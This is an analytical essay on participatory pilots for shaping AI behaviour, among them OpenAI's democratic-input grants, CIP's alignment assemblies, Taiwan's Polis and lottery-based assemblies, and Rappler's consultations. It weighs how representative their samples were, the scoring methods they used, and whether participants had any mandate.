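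To find answers with broad support, the team scored each one by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. Suppose 90% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 55% of Republicans agree with one answer, and 72% of each group agree with another. If the groups are equal in size, the first answer has more support overall (75% against 72%) but a lower score (55 against 72). Polis derives its opinion groups from the votes, while Konya and colleagues defined theirs in advance by age, gender, religion, race, education and party.

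All three policies had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, including the one on vaccines, which the team had picked as a hard test. If each party made up a third of the 1,000 voters, the margin of error for each party's figure would be about 5 points, so chance cannot explain the majorities. Support for individual clauses, rather than whole policies, ranged from 63% to 95%. The lowest was for a clause in the medical policy that has the assistant offer scientific information but no diagnosis.

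The final vote is better evidence than anything in Collective Constitutional AI that the output reflects what people think, because a new sample of people approved the final wording after the model, the organisers and the experts had all changed it. But the voters saw only one policy, and they might also have approved a rival policy on vaccines. In Meta's forum, for example, Brazilian majorities supported two conflicting rules.

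It is less clear how far the votes reflect considered opinion. Participants received information and arguments, but the organisers wrote the educational materials, and participants never talked to one another directly. Support for a policy rose after participants went through it clause by clause, which Konya and colleagues treat as basic evidence of deliberation. But there was no control group, so support could also have risen because people who had just approved a series of clauses felt they ought to approve the whole policy.

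The scoring rule can also miss a minority that is spread evenly across groups. OpenAI's summary of the programme's lessons mentions that every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and who strongly disagreed with the outcomes. If such people make up 15% of every party, age group and religion, a policy they strongly oppose can still have 85% support in each, and the score will not show their opposition. Some of this dissent is preserved in the reasons against a policy that accompany it to the final vote, but not in the policy itself. Konya and colleagues list the focus on consensus among the limitations of their process, and note that it does not handle cases where a decision is necessary but no consensus exists.

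### A statement for every fifth of the sample

The Generative Social Choice team, most of them at Harvard, aimed to preserve differences of opinion in a short list of statements, possibly conflicting, that represents each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences, has long dealt with a similar problem in committee elections. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats statements as the candidates, including statements that nobody has written yet.

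They call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Take *n* people and a list of *k* statements, and match each person to one statement so that every statement has an equal share of the people, *n*/*k*. Let *u<sub>i</sub>*(α) be the rating that person *i* would give a statement α, and let ω(*i*) be the statement matched to that person. The list fails if there is a group *S*, a possible statement α and a rating θ such that

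$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

With 100 people and five statements, *n*/*k* is 20. Suppose 20 people think a chatbot should forget everything when a conversation ends, and each would say that a statement to this effect captures their opinion "perfectly". The list fails if it matches all 20 to statements they rate lower, because they agree on a statement and there are enough of them to fill one of the five places, as there would not be with 19.

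A larger group can claim more places on the list. If 60 people share the view, two statements expressing it can serve only 40 of them. The remaining 20 can object, so the list needs a third. Without the rule about equal shares, one statement would be enough for all 60. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite. A list with one statement for each side would offer everybody something they like, but a reader would think opinion was evenly divided.

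Strictly, the guarantee ensures only that at least one member of a group of 20 gets a statement as good as the one the group could have agreed on. The other 19 may get worse statements, because they are too few for the guarantee to cover them as a group. But a statement that perfectly suits one member of a like-minded group will usually suit the others, so this gap matters less than it might seem.

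The procedure builds the list in five rounds. In each round, a language model searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The procedure adds that statement to the list, removes the 20 people who rate it highest, and repeats the search with the people who remain. To see why this works, take any 20 people who could agree on a statement, and consider the first round that removes one of them. All 20 were still present when that round began, so the model could have chosen their statement. The statement it did choose must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so the person removed rates it at least as highly as the least enthusiastic of the 20 rates their shared statement.

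The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and correctly predicts everyone's ratings, but GPT-4 did neither. When Fish and colleagues tested it on 600 known ratings, its predictions were usually within one step on a five-step scale. Boehmer and colleagues later proved that a modified procedure still gives a weaker guarantee when the model makes mistakes. For example, a group might have a claim only if it has 30 members instead of 20 and could agree on a statement that its members would rate at least two steps higher than what they got.

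In the pilot, on 1 and 2 November 2023, 100 US residents wrote about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of the five resulting statements, two were mainly about giving users control over what a chatbot remembers and how much it adapts, two were about privacy and consent to data collection, and one called for chatbots to avoid false or misleading information. The repetition surprised the researchers, so they read the original answers and found that 72 of the 100 participants had raised privacy, user control or both. By the arithmetic above, 72 people who share a concern are entitled to three places on the list, but these themes had four. Truthfulness had one, although 48 people had mentioned it, 32 of whom had also mentioned privacy or control. The format contributed to this imbalance because every statement had to give the single most important rule.

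Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to another 100 US residents and matched 20 people to each one. Seventy-five people said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody preferred any of the other four statements to the one they were assigned.

This is a good result, but 93 out of 100 is less impressive than it looks, because privacy and honesty are easy to agree with. Of the first 100 participants, 49 said that an example statement about letting users opt out of personalisation captured their opinion perfectly, and GPT-4 had written that statement before it saw anyone's answers. Fish and colleagues warn against comparing the two surveys directly, since the first group had thought about the subject for longer. Still, the pilot did not include a rival list, so it does not show how much the elaborate procedure added. Boehmer and colleagues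 offer some evidence that it helps. Their version did better than four simpler methods in both satisfaction and proportionality when tested on drug reviews and on opinions about improving a city.

Of the seven people who felt less well represented, four didn't trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all the data outweighed the risks. Neither view was entitled to a place among the statements, but the first is a serious objection to the four statements on privacy and control, which are worth little if companies ignore users' choices.

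This pilot meets the test for representation of perspectives better than the Collective Dialogues do, at least for views that a fifth of the sample holds. A view that none of the 100 participants expressed is not guaranteed representation, however many people hold it elsewhere. Even a random sample would be unreliable near the threshold, because a view held by exactly 20% of the country would have fewer than 20 supporters among 100 people about 46% of the time. The second survey extends the evidence to similar recruits from Prolific, but not to people who would never join a survey panel.

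### Values in place of votes

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, doubted that opinions about a chatbot's answers were the right thing to collect. They thought people who disagree about abortion might agree on what matters when someone asks for advice about it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice, because paying attention to them is part of living well.

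Each of the 500 participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as how to deal with a son who refuses to do his homework. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed them about how ChatGPT should respond. If they answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asked about their own experiences or people they admired until it could write a "values card", which they could edit. Asked about a Christian girl considering an abortion, someone might begin by saying that she should follow her religious leader. The card might then describe helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

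Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. In one, a parent who used to focus on discipline comes to see that stirring a child's curiosity covers everything that matters. Participants read three stories each and judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most thought so, the team drew a link from the first value to the second. The team then ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to links from highly ranked values.

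The ranking can therefore differ from a vote count, as the team intended. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that averaging people's values, or picking the most popular, would discard what some people have learned from experience. They report that a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a participant who had considered an abortion herself, rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, while its position by direct votes fell slightly. This may be a good way to find wise advice, but it means the top of the graph does not show which values are most common among Americans, or even among the participants.

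Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. People whose first answers were slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. This is direct evidence that participants accepted how the cards described their values, and Collective Constitutional AI did not collect such evidence. But the cards leave out part of what some participants wanted. Someone who first said the chatbot should tell the girl not to have an abortion may sincerely endorse a card about wise mentors and still want the chatbot to tell her not to have one.

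The evidence of agreement on which values are wiser is weaker. Each of the 500 participants judged at most three stories, which gives at most 1,500 judgments, or about 15 for each of the graph's 100 links. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023) reports that of 71 possible links with enough votes, the team dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. But the team had instructed GPT-4 to make the change of mind in each story look like a gain in wisdom. A better test would give other participants equally persuasive stories in which the parent moves from curiosity to discipline.

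The institute hopes for a model that people worldwide would consider wise, but the values it has gathered so far come from Americans. It also cautions that participants judged only the process. None had used a model trained on the graph, and the institute expects satisfaction to fall once the values have effects that some people dislike.

### When a model writes the words

In all three projects, GPT-4 wrote much of the text that people's opinions depended on. Fish and colleagues see this as a way around an old limit on voting. In the Brexit referendum, voters could choose only to leave the European Union or to stay, so a compromise could not win no matter how many of them might have preferred it. A model can use what people say they want to generate an option that was not on the ballot.

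The model can also distort what people said. GPT-4's statements varied with the wording of the request and the order in which it received the participants' answers. When writing for a large group at once, it tended to produce bland text meant to please everybody. The team therefore generated several statements for small groups of like-minded people and selected the one with the best predicted ratings. But the same model predicted the ratings, so any bias it had against a viewpoint could affect both the writing and the selection.

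Lazar and Manuali (2024) object on broader grounds in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They argue that taking part in democratic decisions has a value of its own, which people lose if a machine does it for them, and that people with conflicting interests need a fair and transparent procedure to settle their differences. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions, but think the models could help citizens find information and debate in public. They also observe that Democratic Fine-Tuning loses a great deal by turning a whole conversation into a few values.

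Their point about transparency is strong. Participants have no equivalent of an election recount for checking why a model combined their answers with someone else's. Fish and colleagues concede that this lack of transparency may be their biggest challenge. To address it, they would have people judge the output without the model's help, as their second sample did. They also suggest letting participants propose statements alongside the model and choose between them by vote, which would cost more and be harder to do with large numbers. Konya and colleagues already end their process with a human vote, and according to the OpenAI summary, their participants found such a mixture of AI and human steps trustworthy. Such a vote can expose a bad statement but is worse at revealing one the model never wrote. Fish and colleagues learned about the missing views mainly because they had asked people to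 explain their ratings.

### Who the online samples missed

Some grant teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how models behave. All three American projects recruited through Prolific, so this affects them all, and their high approval figures are weaker evidence together than figures from three different kinds of sample would be. As with Meta's volunteers, balancing the samples by party or age does not remove this bias. Konya and colleagues accept that their process works only for populations generally online and comfortable with technology. At the demo day, their presenter said that the goal was to align AI with humanity, not with the US population, and that they had started with the easier part.

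Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to technology, partly because the recruitment platforms did not reach them. Weighting the responses cannot correct for people who are missing from the sample altogether.

OpenAI also reports that many teams saw public opinion change frequently, even from one day to the next. It concludes that a consultation should be thorough enough to capture values that rarely change, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes of view. It gives no figures, and some of the movement may have been noise. If 60% of a population holds an opinion, two random samples of 300 people can differ by up to about 8 points through chance alone. If the changes were real, they limit what a single survey can support. Fish and colleagues, for example, collected opinions and tested their statements within two days, so their result shows only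 that the list fitted opinion that week.

### Attempts to reach other people

Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, tried to reach people an online survey would miss. Between September and November 2023 it held over a dozen consultations, online and in person, with participants from across the country and various sectors. People moderated some discussions, while in others ChatGPT asked questions in a chat room as a moderator called Rai. According to Rappler, participants found the discussions with human moderators more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy.

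The team transcribed the spoken discussions with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software. In Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, some of the errors significantly changed the meaning of what participants had said. The transcripts therefore misrepresented some of the people Rappler had made a special effort to include. Americans typing in English on Remesh did not face this risk. The consultations produced at least 95 policy ideas, though the team concluded that experts would have to turn them into enforceable rules. The ideas are evidence of concerns that exist in the Philippines, but because they came from invited groups, they do not show how common each concern is.

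Inclusive.AI deliberately chose which groups to represent. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2023) announced that the team would work with underserved populations, including teenagers and older adults. Such a sample can include views that a national sample of a few hundred people would contain only once or twice, if at all, but it cannot represent a whole country.

The team also tested voting rules that take account of how strongly people feel, giving participants tokens to distribute across statements instead of a single vote. Suppose 100 people have ten tokens each. If 70 mildly oppose a rule and put two tokens each against it, while 30 strongly support it and put six each in favour, the rule wins by 180 to 140. Tokens would have given more influence to the small group in the Collective Dialogues that objected so strongly to restrictions, so the result would have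 been a weaker measure of what most people wanted. Participants in Inclusive.AI considered a method more democratic and fair if it registered strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) later had 114 people use the platform to deliberate on how AI models should handle politically sensitive videos. They first interviewed ten journalists so they could compare the participants' views with an expert reading of the videos.

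## Whom the alignment assemblies represented

Rappler and Inclusive.AI sought out particular people, while other grant teams took whoever an online panel supplied. The alignment assemblies of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) varied just as widely in whom they reached. CIP's founding statement defines "alignment" as bringing technology into line with collective values, and describes the "assemblies" as online conversations among "regular people" across a country or the world, guided by the participants themselves. CIP wanted to put the results directly in front of AI companies and policymakers within months instead of years.

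This definition leaves open how organisers should choose the people. The Collective Intelligence Project describes its first pilot as a consultation of "global policymakers" from the Summit for Democracy, who are not regular people. Other assemblies consulted a balanced sample of Americans, volunteers in two Taiwanese cities, or the Creative Commons community. The term "citizens' assembly" usually has a narrower meaning. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, wants a lottery to select everyday people who are broadly representative of all walks of life. Someone who knows only that meaning could easily assume that every alignment assembly had a similar claim to represent the public.

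### The risks that worried Americans

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) held an assembly with OpenAI that asked Americans what they most wanted to measure and prevent in large language models. The *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes a sample of 1,000 people, balanced on age, gender, income and region, and presents these breakdowns as matching the census. The regional breakdown matches well, but people aged 75 and over made up 4.1% of the sample and about 9% of American adults in the 2020 census. CIP told prospective participants that the process would inform decisions at leading AI labs, which may have appealed most to people who already had opinions about AI. However, the report describes no filter for interest in AI like the one used in Collective Constitutional AI, so this sample was probably closer to the general public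 than that one.

Participants chose between pairs of statements about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe. CIP wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants contributed the other 44. The top statement, with a score of 67, was about people understanding how AI works and not relying too heavily on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, with 66. The last-place statement was a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

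Participants wrote only a third of the statements but all of the top five. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. Some of the effect may be noise, because late submissions go through fewer comparisons and their scores are less certain. Still, it is good evidence that the organisers had missed some ideas, or at least had not put them in the words people preferred. CIP had designed the exercise to produce ideas for evaluations (tests of a model), but participants kept returning to who would govern the technology.

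CIP concluded that people want regulation and care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The first conclusion is better supported, although someone could reject AI "running wild" and still prefer light regulation. The second depends on averages for 15 categories of statements. The two highest categories, oversight and understanding, contained five statements each, so a few badly worded additions could have lowered either average. Paired choices also show only which statement people prefer, so someone who ranks oversight above misinformation may be very worried about both.

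Opposition to AI as a whole could not appear in the ranking, because the moderators removed statements that CIP could not act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing them was reasonable for a list of things to evaluate, but the result fails the test for representation of perspectives because it excludes one of the perspectives on AI.

Six participants then joined a roundtable with OpenAI. CIP had contacted the first few people who expressed interest and spoken to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available. One used ChatGPT every day and compared it to GPS, which had made people stop memorising routes. Another learned during the discussion that he could not teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it. These conversations helped explain the top-ranked statement, but six early volunteers could not represent the other 994 participants.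 OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, who are a different constituency from the American public, so a claim about the public would have to exclude their votes.

### Taiwan's volunteers

Taiwan's first process began in July 2023 with an open consultation on Polis. *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, by the Taiwanese government innovation team PDIS, says developers linked Polis to outside sign-on systems to confirm that participants were genuine. This makes it harder for one person to take part under multiple accounts, but it doesn't help reach people who haven't heard of the consultation.

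By 1 August, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, or about 21 votes each. The software placed 260 of the voters in opinion groups, so any measure of agreement between the groups left out more than a third of the voters. 95% of 145 voters agreed that AI-generated content should have its sources labelled, and 92% of 166 agreed that civil servants should have training before they use AI in their work.

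The organisers also used the statements that divided people to identify the topics that most needed discussion. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, a Chinese-language draft of its results page, lists ten of these statements. One was about whether people can trust the government's use of AI. 36% agreed and 35% disagreed, though only 48 people had voted. Government use of AI became one of six workshop themes. Collective Constitutional AI had used Polis votes to discard contested statements, so the Taiwanese organisers did more to preserve the range of perspectives.

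The workshops were less open than the online stage. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs invited experts from industry, government and universities, along with individuals interested in AI, according to its *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*. Most of the 95 participants were volunteers who had contributed to the Ideathon, the ministry's ideas competition. The ministry reports that 61% of participants were men, about 40% were aged 18 to 29, and 87% were under 50. Over 60% worked in digital technology or design, and 17% belonged to government bodies.

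Facilitators opened the day with a play in which an employee secretly uses AI to enter a photo competition and a schoolboy's face-swapping software humiliates him. Each table then discussed the benefits and risks of AI in the morning and possible policies in the afternoon. In Taipei, participants asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saves. Most tables wanted people to be able to trace the sources of AI content, though a few thought this unnecessary. In Tainan, participants strongly recommended compulsory marks on AI-generated work. National Chengchi University found that the Taipei discussion focused more on ethics, and the Tainan one on practical uses and whether the law could keep up. Each city had about fifty participants, most of them volunteers, so this difference may reflect who signed up more than any difference between the cities.

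The ministry's statement that these participants "represent the people" is somewhat stronger in English than in Chinese. The Chinese draft describes their representativeness as *minjian*, a word for the part of society outside government. In both versions, the ministry still calls the results a sufficient basis for the legitimacy of national governance. That claim is far too strong for results from 95 people drawn from a competition's mailing list and expert invitations.

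The organisers are more careful elsewhere in the same documents, where they acknowledge the excess of designers and recommend giving more thought to representativeness in future events. The Chinese draft adds that an event that strictly needs to represent society could use systematic sampling, which takes people at regular intervals from a list, or purposive sampling, which picks them for particular characteristics. The organisers also point out that one aim of the workshops was to revise the Ideathon's entry rules. Past entrants were a sensible group to consult on those rules, though a poor one to consult on the future of work.

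### Taiwan's lottery

The assembly of March 2024 began with 200,000 text messages sent at random from 111, the government's official sender number. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time and a member of CIP's original assemblies team, calls the method a "lottocracy", in which anyone who receives the message can become a representative, "like a juror".

Tang and ministry staff described the selection to a British government team that May, according to a transcript on archive.tw. About 170,000 of the messages arrived. The ministry then drew a stratified random sample, matched to the population, from the people willing to take part. Staff named residence, gender and occupation as categories, and Tang has elsewhere added education. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports 1,760 valid responses and 447 participants, of whom 436 stayed to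 the end and completed both the before and after questionnaires.

Tang has described the 447 as "statistically the same as the wider polity", and told the British team that the sampling was at least as rigorous as in the most rigorous polls. Texting random numbers is a better start than using an opt-in panel, because enthusiasts cannot arrange to receive a text, and people who have never joined a survey panel are as likely to receive one as people who have. But only about 1% of the messages that arrived led to a valid response, so the respondents largely selected themselves.

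Suppose half of the population worries about online fraud. If 1.6% of that half and 0.4% of the other half respond, the overall response rate is 1%, and 80% of the respondents are worried. Stratifying by gender, education and occupation, like the weighting in Meta's forum, may not correct this imbalance. The ministry could not check whether it did, because it never learned the opinions of people who ignored the text message.

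People may also have been able to apply without being selected by the lottery. On Cofacts, a Taiwanese service where volunteers check suspicious messages, a user confirmed that the invitation was real and noted that the ministry's website linked to what appeared to be the same sign-up form. If it was the same form, the ministry would have had to exclude applicants it had not texted to keep the assembly a pure lottery.

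The sample was also imbalanced by design. Of the 44 discussion groups, 12 consisted of digital practitioners and 32 of general citizens. If the groups were of similar size, practitioners made up about 27% of the assembly, which is surely well above their share of the population. Separating the groups spared ordinary citizens from having to argue with professionals. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' descriptions of the whole assembly vary. *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly* refers to 450 "everyday citizens", while another ministry announcement lists experts, scholars, citizens, communities and digital professionals.

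Tang's defence of holding the event online is more persuasive. The event was about false information on large platforms, so the most relevant public was internet users, who in Taiwan include nearly everyone except the very old. People who find it hard to travel could take part from home. Tang conceded that a consultation on the rights of people over 80 might need a different method.

### What the 447 concluded

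In an afternoon of Deliberative Polling, participants watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each and discussed four questions, all about large platforms. Liu reports that they answered knowledge questions more accurately afterwards. However, they had less time to learn than participants in Meta's weekend forum.

After the discussion, 89% of participants thought platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content. Support had risen by 2.6 percentage points, a net change of about 11 people. Even if every practitioner was in favour, at least 85% of the other participants were too, so the extra practitioners did not create the majority. For the proposal to lack a majority among Taiwanese adults, support among people who didn't respond would have to be about 39 points lower than among participants. That is unlikely for such an uncontroversial idea, which most participants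 supported before discussing it.

Another figure from the assembly is harder to interpret because two accounts describe it differently. Liu writes that about 85% of citizen participants supported stronger self-regulation by the platforms. Tang told the British team that more than 85% were happy for the state to hold "slightly more power than before" if it wrote their expectations into law. These may answer two different questions, and a person can want both. But the assembly's first topic was whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision, so a legislator who hears only that "85% agreed" could take it as support for either option. The percentage shows what participants thought only when it is reported with the exact wording of the question.

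The ministry's summary gives three conclusions. The public should take part in making AI rules, which should come with penalties. Platforms should analyse doubtful content and provide reliable ways to verify information. They should also manage information and keep it secure, so that people can more easily choose platforms they trust. A year later, Tang recalled the main recommendation as requiring social media advertisements to carry a digital signature identifying who paid for them. Signatures are one way to provide verification, but the summary published after the event mentions neither signatures nor advertisements.

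Tang has also explained that participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go further. This discourages extreme proposals, but a view held by one person at every table would have about 10% support and could fail at all 44 tables. The list of conclusions is likely to omit such a view, though the questionnaires can show how many people hold it if they include a question about it.

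### Finding ideas and counting supporters

Supporters of lotteries usually argue that open participation lets everyone speak but attracts motivated people, while a lottery excludes most people so that those who take part resemble the public. Taiwan's experience is stronger evidence that open participation attracts motivated people than that it lets everyone speak or that a lottery produces a group resembling the public.

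| | Polis, July 2023 | Workshops, August and September 2023 | Assembly, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route in | Open online | Volunteers and invited experts | Text to random numbers, then stratified selection |
| Participants | 403 voters | 95 | 447 |
| Main imbalance | People who knew of the consultation and cared enough to vote | Young people, men, technology and design | People willing to respond; extra digital practitioners |
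| Could participants set the agenda? | Yes, by adding statements | Partly, within six themes | No, the organisers set four questions |
| Claim the result can support | These concerns exist in Taiwan | Engaged volunteers and experts recommend these policies | Large majorities of willing citizens hold these views after a short discussion |

Tang defends using both methods on the grounds that they suit different stages. Polis works best at the beginning, when officials cannot list all the issues in advance. In 2023 few people had a settled idea of what AI safety involved, so it made sense to let interested people identify the problems. By 2024 the ministry had chosen a problem that almost anyone would recognise, and wanted to know which remedies the public would support. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, the report of one of OpenAI's grant teams, recommends a similar sequence, in which diverse groups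 set the agenda and new deliberations are then held on narrower decisions.

The reasoning is sound because a proposal can be good even if only one person has thought of it. Enthusiasts do little harm by submitting more than their share of ideas, but it is harmful to count their votes and report the total as public opinion. The Chinese draft avoids this mistake with the Polis results by describing the majority view as that of the people who responded.

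CIP's risk assembly let people write their own statements, and participants' statements took the top five places, but only people CIP had recruited could contribute. A randomly selected assembly could also let its members write statements. To justify letting anyone in, organisers need to show that an open invitation finds ideas that random selection would miss.

An open call is probably better than a random sample at finding ideas when the relevant knowledge is rare. If one person in 10,000 has worked on detecting AI-generated images, a random sample of 447 has only about a 4% chance of including one, while an open call that circulates among engineers will almost certainly reach several. A random sample is probably better at including views that are uncommon but not rare. If 1% of the population shares an experience, such as losing savings to a deepfake, a sample of 447 will include at least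 one such person about 99% of the time. An open workshop might include none, because they may not follow the ministry's competitions or have a free Saturday. The best method for finding ideas therefore depends on whether the organisers lack expertise or the experience of people who seldom volunteer.

Running the two methods in sequence also has a drawback, because the self-selected first stage shapes the agenda for the second. The participants of 2023 raised several large issues, including who would benefit from the labour that AI saves, but the ministry took only false information to the national sample. Tang notes that it was one of the main harms to emerge from the Ideathon, and that delegates at the Summit for Democracy had broadly agreed it should come first. Those are reasonable grounds, but both groups were far from typical of Taiwan. The 447 randomly selected participants could choose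 between remedies, but nobody asked them whether they would rather have discussed jobs. Selecting participants by lottery can correct the first stage's bias in the answers, but not in the choice of issue unless those participants also have a say over the agenda.

### A membership and the world

The Creative Commons assembly asked how the foundation should respond when companies train AI on work released under its licences. The natural constituency for this question is the Creative Commons community, whose members have a particular interest in the answer because they chose to share their work on certain terms. The participants therefore did not need to resemble a national population.

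The assembly took place around the foundation's 2023 global summit, which attracts its most committed supporters. Participants could reasonably advise the foundation on behalf of that active community. They are a less reliable guide to the opinions of a photographer who once chose a licence on a website and has not thought about it since, even though AI companies may be training on her pictures. The foundation could not select licence users by lottery or ballot all of them, as a membership organisation can with its members, because there is no list of everyone who has used a Creative Commons licence.

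CIP has since moved from single countries and communities to a much larger constituency with its Global Dialogues, repeated consultations that compare attitudes to AI across world regions. In 2025 it devoted a round to AI agents, developed with the industry-wide forum that Meta and Stanford were organising. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* introduces the round with the question "What does the world want from future AI agents?" CIP asked participants how far they would trust an agent to act for them and which trade-offs they would accept, such as the one between close oversight and the effort it takes.

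The announcement reports that 31.9% of people in Asia trust AI companies, which it calls high, and that trust in government there is lower, while the reverse is true in Europe. It does not explain how CIP recruited the participants or how many came from each country, and a figure for Asia depends heavily on both. For example, if 40% of Indian participants and 20% of Japanese participants trusted AI companies, a sample with equal numbers from each country would put trust at 30%, and one that was four-fifths Indian would put it at 36%. CIP also asked its readers to pass on the forum's call for participants once it opened. People recruited this way would resemble the volunteers in Taipei and Tainan more than the people who received a text from 111.

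## Whether the participants had a mandate or anyone to answer to

The people of Brazil did not authorise the 336 Brazilian participants to speak for the country about chatbots, and no other population in the pilots authorised its participants either. Better samples would not have changed this, because authorisation and accountability both depend on who controlled the process.

| Pilot | Who chose the constituency | Who framed the questions | Who could end the process | Who owed an answer to whom |
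|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants | Each team | OpenAI listed eight questions; teams could write their own | OpenAI | Teams owed OpenAI a public report |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | No stated duty to participants |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and CIP | Anthropic and CIP; participants could add statements | Anthropic and CIP | No stated duty to participants |
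| Meta's forums | Meta, by choosing the countries | Meta and Stanford | Meta | Meta undertook to publish updates |
| CIP's risk assembly | CIP | CIP; participants could add statements | CIP | OpenAI undertook to consider and respond to the findings |
| Taiwan's assembly | The digital ministry | The ministry and its organisers | The ministry | The ministry answered to the legislature |

The commissioners could end these exercises because they paid for or ran them. A company can give up this kind of control, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts should stay on its platforms. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust and has pledged to carry out its rulings unless that would break the law. The Community Forums have no comparable protection. Meta announced its forum on the metaverse in *Improving People's Experiences Through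 Community Forums* (2022), writing that the Behavioural Insights Team would host the event "on our behalf".

### Control of the questions

OpenAI's eight questions all concerned how a model should behave. OpenAI said it chose this focus because researchers could change a model to follow a recommended policy and compare it with the unchanged version. It acknowledged that the list left out matters such as AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits. An opinion piece on Democracy Technologies faults the list for also omitting the subjects on which critics most often attack the company, such as transparency, copyright in training data and the use of resources. Teams could write their own questions, but the grants covered only model behaviour, which does not include whether OpenAI may train on a novelist's books.

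Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult, and broad enough to affect more than one product. Its generative AI and governance teams chose the topics for the 2023 forum with Stanford. This gave people outside the company some influence over the agenda, but the populations whose opinions the forum measured had none. Meta writes that it focused the earlier metaverse forum on closed virtual spaces so that the results could guide products such as Horizon Worlds.

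Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had more freedom because they could propose rules, but the organisers still decided which proposals were relevant and how much support a rule needed. In Taiwan, volunteers influenced the themes of the 2023 workshops, but the ministry chose the one issue it put to the random sample.

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines who commissioned the projects at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, what remit each had, and how the deliberation worked. Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies that governments also restrict what citizens may discuss, which puts a "ceiling" on the deliberation before anyone selects the participants. Agenda control is therefore a problem in government projects too, though voters can at least punish a government that leaves out an awkward subject.

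Control of the agenda would limit even a genuine mandate. If American voters had elected the 393 Americans in Meta's forum, these delegates could still have rated only the proposals they were given. The election would not have helped a voter who cared most about how much electricity data centres use.

### The argument that nobody had a mandate

The case against a mandate can be set out in four steps:

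1. Participants have a mandate to speak for a population only if that population, or a body it has authorised, gave it to them.
2. The populations in the pilots neither chose the participants nor agreed to the procedure that selected them.
3. No body with authority from those populations gave the participants a mandate on their behalf.
4. Therefore, the participants had no mandate.

The first premise doesn't require an election. Jurors meet it because an elected legislature wrote the rules for selecting them and gave them their task. But the premise rules out a mandate based on resemblance alone. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* describes the supporters of proportional representation who wanted a parliament to be "the most exact possible image of the country". Proportional representation turns votes into seats, so the members of such a parliament would have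 had their voters' authority as well as resembling them.

The second premise is true of every pilot. The third is true of the companies' pilots, but Taiwan's assembly had a public commissioner, so it needs separate treatment.

Collective Constitutional AI explicitly avoided suggesting that its participants "spoke for" anyone, so the objection that they lacked a mandate does not undermine it. The objection is more serious for Taiwan's ministry, which described the 95 people at its workshops as representing the people and providing a basis for national governance.

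A similar argument applies to accountability, since the people whom the participants resembled could not question, overrule or remove them. This is hard to dispute, and the replies below are all about authorisation.

### An equal chance of selection

Defenders of lotteries can argue that an equal chance of selection substitutes for a vote. If every adult is equally likely to be selected, the organisers have favoured nobody, and those who miss out can accept the result because they might have been chosen themselves.

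This shows that the selection was fair, but not that anyone agreed to it. If a developer draws one villager's name from a hat and asks that person to approve the sale of the village hall, every villager has had the same chance of being chosen, but none has agreed to let that person decide. If the village had first voted to settle the matter by lot, that vote would have given the person a mandate.

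The reply also requires that people have an equal chance of selection, which most of the pilots did not offer. Anthropic, Meta and several of OpenAI's grant teams recruited from opt-in panels. A person who had never joined one could not be selected, so the reply would not apply to these pilots even if it were sound.

Taiwan's text messages to random numbers came much closer to giving everyone an equal chance of selection, but someone with two phones had two chances of being invited, and the organisers gave digital practitioners 12 of the 44 discussion groups. If practitioners make up 5% of adults and the groups were of equal size, a practitioner was about seven times as likely as another citizen to end up in the assembly (27.3% ÷ 5%, divided by 72.7% ÷ 95%). Practitioners' expertise may be a good reason to overrepresent them, but the principle of equal chances cannot justify it.

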